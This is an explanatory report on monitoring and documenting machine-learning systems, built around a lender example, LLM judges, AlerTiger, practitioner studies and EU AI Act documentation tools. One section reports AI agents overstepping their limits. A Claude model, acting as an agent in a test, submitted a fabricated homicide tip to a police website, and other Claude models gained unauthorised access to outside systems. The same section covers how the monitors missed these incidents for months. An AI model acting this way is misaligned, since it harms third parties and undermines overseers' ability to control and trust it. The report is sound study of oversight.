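The lender's assistant produces text, which is hard to sort into bands, but some ordinary monitors still work. The lender can track response time, cost and error rates, and a simple rule can flag any answer that does not cite a passage from the manual. The lender can also turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If this month's questions lie far from last month's, officers are probably asking about something new. This comparison does not show whether the answers are right.

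Suppliers increasingly offer a judge to assess the answers themselves. This is a second language model that grades the first one's output against written instructions. At the lender, the judge would receive the officer's question, the retrieved passages, the answer, and an instruction to check whether the passages support the answer. It should catch the mistake about the ski instructor's seasonal income, because the answer contradicted the retrieved passage. If the manual had been out of date, the answer would have matched the passage and the judge would have passed it.

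In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues treat retrieval quality and generation quality as separate things to monitor, because a poor answer can result from a search that missed the right passage or from a model that misread it, and a single overall grade doesn't show which happened.

Agents' intermediate steps also need monitoring. Suppose the lender's agent, which gathers documents and prepares loan decisions, approves a loan before the credit file has arrived. If the file later turns out to be clean, the final decision will look correct, but a rule that checks the order of steps in the trace would catch the problem. Other rules can flag loops, unnecessary tool calls and unfinished tasks. Subtler faults, such as misunderstanding the applicant's request, require an LLM judge or a person to read the whole trace. In the 2026 review, all the material on monitoring how agents carry out tasks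 comes from outside academic publishing.

### What a judge's alerts are worth

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers and 0.5 per cent of them are bad. The judge flags 80 per cent of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of good ones (its specificity).

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
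| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 alerts are correct, or about one in thirteen. The judge wrongly flags only 5 per cent of good answers, but there are so many good answers that these false alerts far outnumber the correct ones. If an employee needs three minutes for each alert, the lender pays for 27 hours of reading to find 40 bad answers. The judge is still useful as a filter, since 538 answers picked at random would contain about three bad ones. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of 99.6 per cent.

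The judge is much less useful for following the trend. If the share of bad answers doubles to 1 per cent, the number of alerts rises only from 538 to 575, and chance alone moves the count by about 22 in either direction, so a manager watching the dashboard could easily miss the doubling. Conversely, if a supplier update lowers the judge's specificity from 95 to 94 per cent, alerts rise by about 100 although the assistant is no worse than before. A careful lender would therefore keep the judge on one version and rerun it regularly on a set of answers that people have already graded.

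Buyers should be wary of agreement rates for the same reason. In the table, the judge matches the correct verdict on 95 per cent of answers, but a program that passed every answer without reading it would match on 99.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.13 here, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. To show how well a judge works, a supplier should report separately how many bad answers the judge catches and how many good ones it flags, for the kind of failure the buyer cares about.

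Checking the judge's sensitivity on live answers takes a lot of reading. Ten of the 9,462 answers that the judge passed are bad, so a reviewer would read nearly 950 on average to find each one. Planting known bad answers would take less work, but staff can plant only the mistakes they think of.

Naveed and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that researchers have done little to test whether judges agree with users and experts, or whether they are reliable across models, subjects and changing conditions. They want future studies to compare judges with human assessors across all of these, and to report false alarms and missed failures as well as agreement. A lender that installs a judge today should therefore assume it does not know the judge's error rates until it has measured them on its own answers, with its own loan officers or credit experts as graders.

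### AlerTiger at LinkedIn

One of the nine live-production evaluations in the 2026 review covers a tool that monitors more than a thousand models. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that had been running on most of LinkedIn's production models for over a year.

Each day AlerTiger computes statistics for every model's inputs and scores, such as the average of a feature and the share of values that are present. A small neural network uses the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week to forecast today's value and its upper and lower bounds. A second network estimates the probability that the gap between the forecast and the actual value is an anomaly. The system treats the day as abnormal only if the value falls outside the bounds and this probability is at least 20 per cent.

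The forecast leaves out the three most recent days so that it does not adapt to a new fault and fail to flag it. Erratic features get wider bounds to avoid sending engineers too many emails. Optional filters drop anomalies that last less than two days, are mild, or affect a model with under 3 per cent of a product's traffic. However, because the reference is the model's own recent history, a gradual change over many months, like the shift in the lender's incomes, could still go unnoticed.

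The researchers measured accuracy on labelled production data in which 18 periods, and 0.14 per cent of days, were abnormal. They counted a period as abnormal if a model's owners had identified worrying behaviour or worked on a real performance problem.

| Method | Precision | Recall (share of real faults caught) |
|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger without filters | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| AlerTiger with all filters | 0.50 | 0.94 |
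| ARIMA, a standard forecasting method | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Prophet, another forecasting method | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Without filters, then, AlerTiger caught all 18 faults and raised roughly 20 false alarms. The filters removed about three of the false alarms but also made it miss one real fault. Slightly more than half of the alerts were wrong, but this is a good result for such rare faults, and it gives engineers reason to keep checking the alerts. It is also far better than the result from the lender's judge, where only one alert in thirteen was right.

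AlerTiger's advantage over older methods is small. It caught all 18 faults, while ARIMA caught 17 and raised about as many false alarms. With so few faults, the difference could easily be luck. AlerTiger's clearest gain was speed. It finished in 35 minutes, compared with 88 minutes for ARIMA and 14 hours for Prophet. Its perfect recall is uncertain, because a system that catches 81 per cent of faults in the long run could still catch all 18 by chance. The labels also leave out any fault that neither AlerTiger nor the engineers noticed. If owners learned of some faults from AlerTiger's own alerts, its measured recall is too high.

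Xu and colleagues also describe two faults that the system caught in daily use. In one, nine features of a model changed together. The owners found that a redesign of the user interface had altered the format of the tracking data, so the features were missing for the affected members. They retrained the model on the new format, and its business results improved significantly. In the other, several features of a new model had the same value for every member because the live system was filling in defaults. These features were among the model's most important, and the engineers fixed them before completing the launch.

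In both cases people noticed the alert, found the cause and corrected it, which is strong evidence that a monitor can lead to repairs. The errors resemble the lender's faulty income field, and a human reviewer would struggle to spot them among thousands of features. But Xu and colleagues chose these cases as success stories. The study compares AlerTiger with other detection methods, not with teams working without a monitor, so it can't show how much sooner the engineers found the faults or how many they would have found anyway.

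### Other live deployments, hospitals and banks

*Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* (2018), another of the nine, is a case study of an early intervention system for police officers in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. The system identifies officers at risk of a serious incident so that their supervisors can step in. These interventions make ground truth especially hard to establish. If a supervisor gives a flagged officer extra training and no incident follows, the alert may have been false or the training may have worked. A holdout group could separate the two explanations, but it would require deliberately withholding help from some officers, which could harm the public.

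The review's other named examples are Data Sentinel, a data-checking platform with more than a thousand users, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a language model's traffic for attempts to get around its safety rules. Unlike AlerTiger, whose false alarms take up engineers' time, the classifiers can block an output themselves, so their false alarms can deny users answers to legitimate questions.

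Little field evidence comes from hospitals and banks, where mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators watch closely. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review reports that evaluations in individual sectors are uncommon, with only a handful in finance and healthcare. It also cites a 2024 scoping review by Andersen and colleagues, which found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of clinical AI. A hospital or lender that buys a monitoring tool today therefore has to rely largely on results from technology companies, which can retrain a model within days and often learn from their users' clicks whether it worked.

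## Finding the cause of an alert and acting on it

An alert shows only that a metric has crossed a threshold. Staff then have to find out whether the change is real, where it started, what caused it and whether it does harm. Someone with the authority to correct it has to act. MLOps tools often hold much of the information for this work but seldom connect it to the alert, so people make most of those connections by hand.

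### One alert at the lender

Suppose the lender receives 400 applications in a normal week and its model rejects 120 of them, or 30 per cent. One Monday a monitor raises an alert because the model rejected 140 applications the week before. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once a year, so the engineer on duty can't yet tell whether anything is wrong. The engineer splits the rejections by website.

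| Source | Applications | Usual rejections | Last week's rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner website | 40 | 12 | 32 |
| All other sources | 360 | 108 | 108 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 140 |

Chance alone would almost never produce 32 rejections instead of 12. The engineer opens a few of the partner's applications, finds yearly incomes of around €2,500, and traces them back through the processing steps. The incomes were already that low when they arrived, so the lender's programs did not corrupt them. The import records show that the partner's data format changed from version 3 to version 4 the previous Monday. The partner had redesigned its form, which now asks for monthly income. This is the fault that barely changed the PSI for income.

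The error matters because it denies about 20 people a week a loan they would otherwise get. If the partner had garbled a field the model hardly uses, the engineer could have waited until the next routine release to fix it.

The engineer can't correct the fault alone, because the data team owns the import program, the partner owns the form, and only the head of credit may suspend automatic rejections. The head of credit should first send the partner's applications to loan officers, which stops the harm while the others fix the fault. The data team then converts the monthly incomes to yearly ones. Since the logs hold every applicant's inputs, the lender can rescore last week's 32 rejections with the right incomes and contact the people it wrongly turned away. A week later, the engineer checks whether the partner's rejection rate is back near 30 per cent.

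### Lineage graphs and version records

The search was easy because the incomes had passed through only a few steps. In a system with hundreds of steps, an engineer needs a record of which steps the data passed through.

A data lineage graph is such a map. Each table, program and model is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that B uses A's output. At the lender, the arrows run from the partner's data through the import program, the applications table and the income features to the scoring model. An engineer can follow them backwards from the model to find every place where the fault could have started, and forwards from the import program to find what else it has affected, perhaps a second model that sets credit limits, whose owners haven't noticed the fault.

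Version records list the changes to code, settings and data formats, with the time of each. Suppose the lender makes 80 changes a week across 400 tables and programs, 20 of which feed the scoring model. With only the version records, the engineer has 80 changes to check as possible causes, and with only the graph, she has 20 tables and programs to check without knowing what changed in them. If the changes are spread evenly, using both leaves her about four changes to check.

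A tool could produce that short list automatically. The developers would first have to register which point in the graph each monitor measures. When an alert fires, the tool would collect all the points upstream, look up their changes since the measure was last normal, and attach the list to the alert. If the monitors aren't linked to the graph, the engineer has to remember that each record exists, open the system that holds it, and compare the times by eye.

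The list of upstream changes to consider grows if people notice the fault late. After 13 weeks, the lender would have about 52 instead of four. A change just before the alert may be a coincidence, so the engineer should test it by running the previous version of the program on the current data. If rejections return to normal, the new version is the likely cause.

Some causes appear in neither record. The lender's graph starts where the partner's data arrive, so it can't show the redesigned form. A rise in interest rates would also be missing, because it has no version number to record.

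### How seven teams trace faults

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed evidence of how teams find the cause of an alert and act on it in practice. It draws on seven focus groups in six organisations, including two separate teams from one bank. The 37 participants were mostly data scientists (17) and machine-learning engineers (15), with three platform engineers and two business staff. In sessions of about an hour, each group mapped its system on a poster and talked through real incidents, including how each problem surfaced and how they found its cause.

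| Session | Sector | Participants | Maturity of monitoring | Data faults dominant | Lineage graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banking | 5 | Early | Yes | No |
| 2 | Banking | 4 | Early | Yes | No |
| 3 | Financial technology | 6 | Advanced | Yes | No |
| 4 | Industrial technology | 4 | Early | No | No |
| 5 | E-commerce | 5 | Early | Yes | No |
| 6 | E-commerce | 4 | Intermediate | Yes | Yes |
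| 7 | Banking | 9 | Intermediate | Yes | Yes |

Data faults, such as stale tables, empty fields and corrupted source data, were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. All the teams collected measurements along their pipelines, and in six sessions they tracked the model's predictions as a general sign of trouble. But a change in predictions can have a cause anywhere upstream. In four sessions, participants said gaps in coverage kept them from working out what an alert meant, especially where one team's system passed data to another's.

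The teams in sessions 6 and 7 had lineage graphs, which software for scheduling data jobs generated automatically. The bank in session 7 noticed a drop in its sample size, looked at the graph and quickly found the filter that had removed the data. The other five teams had no systematic overview of their systems. One of them had "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened" after somebody changed a setting at the point where source data entered the system. The error had passed through several stages before it surfaced as a rise in false positives.

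The team in session 3 was the only one whose monitoring the researchers rated as advanced. It had an established monitoring platform and recorded versions. A participant explained that staff could see the version of a configuration, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden change in the data. The team therefore needed a link between records it already had, rather than more logs or another drift chart.

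However, a graph doesn't help anyone notice a fault. The e-commerce team in session 6 had one but still took a few months to discover that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. The team relied on colleagues to report odd outputs, and one participant called these colleagues "our monitoring tool". In five sessions, product staff and analysts knew what counted as a correct output, but most of the criteria weren't written down.

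The right correction also depends on the cause. Staff in session 3 described temporary events that distorted their training data. The system retrained its model on the distorted data, and once the events had passed, the model performed worse than before. An automatic retraining rule treats every change as lasting, which was sometimes a mistake at this firm.

Monitoring products tend to cover only part of the trail from an alert to its cause. Leest and colleagues note that platforms such as Arize and Fiddler capture the model's inputs and predictions, while Monte Carlo and Datadog capture tables, jobs and the dependencies between them. They think this split probably contributes to the gaps. They also cite a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents had either no monitoring tools or ones they had built themselves, so some teams may be missing part of the trail because they never bought or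 built a tool to capture it.

The study is good evidence that these gaps exist and weaker evidence of how much closing them would save. The researchers heard accounts of incidents but did not examine dashboards or incident tickets. They recruited partly through online MLOps communities, whose members are probably more interested in monitoring than most. They also did not time the same team with and without a graph. The quick diagnosis at the bank and the two-week search involved different faults in different systems, so the bank's filter may have been easier to find.

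### A false police tip in Anthropic's logs

People in the focus groups usually started investigating because something had visibly gone wrong. A case at the AI company Anthropic shows how long a record can go unread when nothing prompts anyone to look at it.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working as an agent in an automated test, where its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In the invented tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website described no perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*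 (2026).

Anthropic's test logs recorded the tip, and Anthropic later published its wording. The police also had a copy in their website's tip records, where the system had marked it as spam. But neither organisation knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in the logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

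A simple rule might not have caught the form submission any sooner. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as admitting that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for logins and purchases would not have flagged the run. To flag it, a monitor or reviewer would have had to identify what this particular form was for.

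Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. The company said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Like the head of credit's suspension of automatic rejections, this prevents further harm without depending on detection. The condition also implies that Anthropic did not yet trust its monitoring to catch such actions. Fortune reports that the company was also changing its training to make them less likely.

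### What prompted the earlier searches

Outside events had led Anthropic to discover more serious incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so these faults also arose where one organisation's work met another's.

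Anthropic says the earliest of the first three cases dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Members of Congress point out in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A transcript is the full record of a model's run, much like a trace.

That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The original search had also begun because of an outside event, a competitor's announcement, and both times the evidence had already been in storage for months.

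Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Reviewing each of those for one minute would have taken a person about 90 working years. Claude reviewed them instead and found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious.

This improves visibility, because no team of people could have read that much. But the search could find only what Anthropic had asked it to look for, in the transcripts Anthropic had included, so its clean result for unauthorised access gave no assurance about false statements to the police. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false murder tip. The two reports don't contradict each other, since Anthropic considers the tip and the other October cases significantly less severe.

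Searching old records also comes too late to block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that works in real time. If it detects a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the test that produced the tip, the model had web access by design, so unexpected access would not have been the warning sign there.

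### METR's reading of examples left out of the public report

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's public account of its monitoring with its internal one, but METR did so for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The public version includes an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited.

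Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's report and did not test the monitors, so they could not say what share of bad actions the monitors miss. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The finding is still persuasive because the evidence against the monitoring came from the company that runs it.

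A buyer of MLOps tools usually has no more information than the public. Before relying on a monitor, a lender should ask the supplier about incidents that the monitor missed or that staff found late, and how they were eventually discovered.

### Time, ownership and the authority to stop a system

Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners, 67 per cent of whom worked in teams of ten people or fewer. Machine-learning engineers made up 24 per cent of respondents and software developers 23 per cent, while only 11 per cent were DevOps engineers, whose main job is to deploy software and keep it running. In many of these teams, the people who build models probably also investigate the alerts, when they have time left from their other work.

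Many of the 70 per cent of respondents who had met problems in live systems described outputs becoming less accurate. The researchers sorted the problems into seven themes, with model performance accounting for 38 per cent. Respondents often used Prometheus and Grafana, general-purpose tools for collecting and displaying measurements. The improvements they wanted included monitors that are generated and installed automatically, and recommendations for resolving a problem after an alert. The wish for recommendations fits the focus groups, where teams could usually see a change but struggled to explain it. It also fits the 2026 review's finding that configuration and investigation remain largely manual.

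The survey drew 35 per cent of its respondents from Pakistan, 23 per cent from Australia and 20 per cent from the United States, so the exact shares it reports are weak evidence about European lenders. Naveed and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 practitioners which found that most models in production had no monitoring, so the firms running those models do not yet face alert fatigue.

A small team can run out of time even when its alerts are good. Suppose the lender gets 20 alerts a week and each takes 45 minutes to investigate, for a total of 15 hours. If the engineer has only six hours, 12 alerts go uninvestigated, and every new monitor adds to the backlog. Skipping alerts becomes a habit, and the engineer is then likely to skip serious ones too.

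The team in session 3 of the focus groups reduced its alert load by treating a shift as relevant only if several measures moved together, for example if the share of missing values in a field rose while the model's predictions changed. This removes many harmless alerts but can delay the discovery of a fault that shows up in only one measure. A lender could apply this rule only to minor features and let a jump in rejections trigger an alert by itself.

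Alerts also have to reach someone who can act on them. In four of the seven focus groups, data engineers were generally responsible for checking data quality, while the machine-learning team saw the strange predictions. If the lender names an owner for every table and program in its lineage graph, the alert about the partner's applications can go to the data team and the engineer at once. The partner needs a named contact too, since it may change its form again.

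People may still disagree about whether anything is wrong. Participants in sessions 6 and 7 reported that data scientists judged a model by whether its predictions matched the true rate in the population, while business staff wanted a steady rate of actions. During a recession, a data scientist at the lender might think a rise in rejections is correct, while a sales manager might find it unacceptable. They should agree beforehand on the rejection rate at which somebody stops the system, because they are unlikely to settle it calmly during an incident.

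Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The engineer who first saw the lender's alert had the competence but not the authority. If the alert had come on a Friday evening while the head of credit was away, the model would have wrongly rejected about six more people by Monday. The lender could avoid this by letting the engineer on duty send one website's applications to loan officers until the head of credit returns. A false alert would give the officers about six extra applications a day to read.

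## Producing technical documentation from development records

After the lender repairs the partner's income field, someone has to record the repair, because the technical documentation must describe relevant changes over a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, this documentation must exist before the system goes on the market and must stay up to date. Much of its content is already in the lender's experiment tracker, model registry and test reports, and some tools can assemble it automatically. These tools copy versions and numbers well, but they are much less useful for the reasons and judgements that make up a large part of the documentation. Researchers have mostly tested whether the output is correct rather than how many hours the tools save.

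### From a training run to a document

The simplest such document is a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, training and performance. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, but *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) found that writing them by hand was slow and that most models had an incomplete card or none.

To make a card for the lender's scoring model, a tool looks in the registry for the version in use, candidate 31, and the training run that produced it. From the tracker it copies that run's data version, settings and test results, including accuracy of 89.8 per cent overall and 88 per cent for low earners. It calculates simple statistics from the training data, such as the share of applications with no stated income. A language model then drafts the descriptive passages from the code and design notes. The tool puts everything into a template, marks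 the fields it could not fill, and passes the draft to a person to correct and approve.

Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe a tool that produces an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the data, models and software in a system. AIGen reads structured values directly from MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, and uses a language model only for text. If one source has no value for a field, the tool tries the next. It lists any required fields that are still empty so a person can complete them.

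Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59 per cent perfect and another 32 per cent good, with only minor omissions. They consistently rated performance metrics and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) as perfect. Descriptions were less reliable, and the "limitations" field often needed information missing from the project's files. The records were complete because the researchers had added MLflow to the projects, so a firm with patchy records is likely to get more gaps in its documentation.

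### Sorting the contents of Annex IV

A model card covers one model, while an Annex IV file covers the whole system and the organisation's controls around it. The items on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page fall roughly into three groups.

| Role of the tool | Annex IV items | Lender's source |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in from records | System and software versions, computing resources, data statistics, test metrics, accuracy by group, list of changes | Registry, tracker, test reports |
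| Draft for a person to correct | Development steps, general logic, architecture, data collection and cleaning, limitations, monitoring system | Code, diagrams, design notes |
| Leave the decision to a person | Intended purpose, reasons for design choices, adequacy of human oversight, suitability of the metrics, risk management | Credit, legal and risk staff |

Some items need both a record and action by a person. A tool can attach the test reports, for example, but the responsible people must date and sign them.

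A tool can also copy a statement of purpose from a design note, but it can't decide whether loan officers may use the score to set credit limits as well. A person also has to judge whether the metrics are suitable. The tool would correctly report an accuracy of 89.8 per cent, but if 90 per cent of the applicants in the test data repaid, a program that approved everyone would be slightly more accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

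*Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) turns a draft version of Annex IV and the articles it refers to into 65 yes-or-no questions, to which the final Act adds six. Of the first 65, 23 concern risk management, about which an experiment tracker holds almost nothing. Only one concerns changes over the system's life, and a registry could largely answer it. Sovrano and colleagues also point out that the Act does not require firms to disclose hyperparameters, so part of what AIGen does perfectly is unnecessary for this file. Some questions take much longer to answer than others, so these counts are only a rough guide to the work involved.

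### The TechOps templates

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides three open-source templates, for data, models and whole applications, and maps them to the Act's requirements. With separate templates, a data team can describe a dataset once, and the documentation of every model that uses it can link to that description. The lender's scoring model and a later model for credit limits could share one description of the credit application data.

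The researchers filled in one example of each template, covering a dataset of skin tones used for fairness checks at an online shop, a model that outlines people in photographs, and a system that monitors building sites for unsafe behaviour. These examples suggest that good documentation improves visibility. A developer who reads the dataset's documentation can easily see that most customers in the dataset have light skin, and can test for worse performance on darker skin before building on it.

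Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, most of them researchers and developers, and revised the templates in three rounds. Eight interviewees worried about entering the same information in several places, so the team colour-coded the fields that people could copy from another template. Seven feared that the templates would overwhelm anyone responsible for only one task. One found it hard to predict inappropriate uses of a model, and no development record would contain that information either.

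The researchers concluded that developers would mainly record information if, while they coded, software generated it and sent it straight to a report. This fits the attitude of the startup's developers, who saw little value in their architecture diagrams beyond compliance. Lucaj and colleagues concede that such thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to sustain. Their evaluation relies on users' opinions and worked examples, and they did not measure how long the templates take to complete.

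### Errors in generated model cards

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested the tool MCGenie on 48 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. MCGenie read each model's files, including any research paper, and wrote a model card with 34 sections. Two other language models checked every section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements.

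The checkers found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, or 54 per cent. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 wrong sections each. This means that about 98 per cent of all sections passed, but nearly half the cards contained a mistake. A reviewer would have to read every section because the mistake could be anywhere. If the same error rate applied to the 71 answers in an Annex IV file, and errors were independent, only about a quarter of files would be free of mistakes:

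0.98⁷¹ ≈ 0.24

About 60 per cent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 per cent were unsupported guesses, as when MCGenie inferred a model's language specialism from its name. Sometimes the sources themselves conflicted. For the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3, the research paper gave 80 frequency bands but the configuration file gave 128, and MCGenie used the paper's figure. Toma and colleagues did not confirm by hand that the flagged passages were wrong, so the error rate is uncertain.

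Omissions were also common. Seventeen generated cards had no information about the training datasets, compared with three of the cards that people had written. When the researchers removed one type of source at a time, removing research papers changed the cards most, and removing configuration files changed them little. Nobody has written a research paper about the lender's scoring model, so the tool will have little to draw on unless the developers wrote detailed notes as they worked. Some of the writing therefore still has to be done during development.

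### Software that looks for gaps in a draft

Sovrano and colleagues studied a different use of AI, in which people wrote the documentation and software looked for missing information. The researchers used IBM's public tutorials to draft documentation for a credit-approval system and a program that predicts medical spending. They deliberately left out anything they could not infer from the tutorials, such as a risk management system. Two of the researchers, neither a lawyer, recorded which of the 65 questions each draft answered.

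The study compared ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and a tool called DoXpert. For each question, DoXpert finds the paragraphs closest in meaning and has ChatGPT 4 answer from those paragraphs alone. The published scores imply the following counts.

| Tool | Credit draft: real gaps found | Credit draft: false gaps | Medical draft: real gaps found | Medical draft: false gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoXpert | 25 of 32 | 4 | 23 of 35 | 0 |
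| ChatGPT 4 | 29 of 32 | 16 | 29 of 35 | 14 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 1 of 35 | 0 |

Sovrano and colleagues rate DoXpert best because it answered 83 per cent of questions correctly on the credit draft and 82 per cent on the medical one, compared with about 70 per cent on each for ChatGPT 4. But ChatGPT 4 found more of the real gaps. A lender that would much rather spend a few minutes checking a false gap than miss a real one might reasonably prefer it. ChatGPT 3.5 was useless for this task. It even accepted the use of interpretable models as evidence of a risk management system that was missing.

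The researchers then filled the gaps that DoXpert had reported, and the credit file grew from 10 to 21 pages. Three legal experts answered the same 65 questions about each revised file. DoXpert matched the majority of experts on 63 questions for the credit system and 55 for the medical one. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched them on 61 and 53, only two fewer in each case.

Across the two revised files, most experts answered "no" to 16 questions, and DoXpert identified only five of these shortcomings. This was expected because the researchers had already fixed the gaps it could detect. A lender that uses one tool both to improve a draft and to approve the final version will have the same problem. In one case, DoXpert counted general fairness scores as the group-specific accuracy figures that Annex IV requires.

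The experts also disagreed among themselves, on 22 per cent of questions for the credit file and 32 per cent for the medical one. They mostly disagreed about how much detail was enough. Only one expert accepted "a dedicated team of data scientists" as identifying who was responsible for the system.

### Agreement with experts on AIReg-Bench and TERE4AI

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge compliance as people with legal training do. Hardly any real AI Act documentation is public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini invent systems for eight high-risk uses and write 120 excerpts of documentation. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, and the researchers steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Three people from a group of six law students, law graduates and lawyers read each excerpt and rated its probability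 of compliance from 1 to 5.

Of the ten language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Others were too lenient, such as OpenAI's o3 mini, which scored 54 per cent of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 per cent lower. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure.

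All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the benchmark can't measure correctness much more precisely than the experts agree with one another. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. One excerpt on risk management for credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would match the median exactly, although one expert thought compliance very unlikely. The systems were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the documentation was true. Real documentation might pass such a review even if the system behaved quite differently from its description.

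TERE4AI, the requirements-writing tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated in November 2026, looks for 44 facts that help determine a system's risk level. It could establish only six of them for the hiring tool and five for the medical tool. All five experts agreed that the hiring tool was high-risk, but only three agreed about the medical tool.

The experts' high ratings of the 37 sampled requirements show little more than that they found few serious faults. At least 95 per cent of the scores on each criterion were favourable, and alpha was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness. The experts, who were not lawyers, compared each requirement with the provisions TERE4AI had cited and did not assess whether it had missed any. A language model that also rated the sample agreed with the expert majority on correctness and completeness every time, but a program that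 gave everything a high score would have done the same. The researchers did not compare TERE4AI with any other tool or with an unaided developer.

None of these results show how many hours the tools save. Sovrano and colleagues recorded that their legal experts took about 90 minutes on average to review a file, but they did not time people writing one with and without the tools.

### A drug application drafted in under four hours

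Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must submit an application that summarises its laboratory and animal studies. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) timed the drafting of these summaries with an AI tool, AutoIND, for two old applications from the drug company Takeda.

| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
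|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 61 | 58 |
| Source pages | 18,870 | 11,425 |
| Estimated hours by hand | About 100 | About 100 |
| Measured hours with AutoIND | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Quality score | 70 per cent | 78 per cent |

The reported saving of about 97 per cent compares a measured time with a manual time that experienced writers at Takeda estimated. They gave the same round number for both applications, even though one had 65 per cent more source pages. If application 1 would really have taken 60 hours by hand, the percentage saved would fall only from 96 to 94, but the hours saved would fall from 96 to 56. A high percentage can therefore hide a large error in the hours saved, which a firm would use to plan its staffing.

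Leaving out later revision makes a bigger difference. The clock stopped at the first draft, yet 35 per cent of the summaries lacked essential details of study design, and the text was three to five times as long as an expert's. Drafts by people need revision too, so the fair comparison is between finished documents:

saving = 1 − (AI drafting + its revision) / (manual drafting + its revision)

If the AI draft of application 1 needed 50 hours of revision and a manual draft needed 20, the time saving would be 55 per cent. With the same revision times, the saving would be 33 per cent if manual drafting actually took 60 hours. These revision times are invented, but they are plausible because an editor has to open the source reports to check an AI draft, while a human writer has already read them. Eser and colleagues expect the time saving to persist through several rounds of revision, but they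 did not test this.

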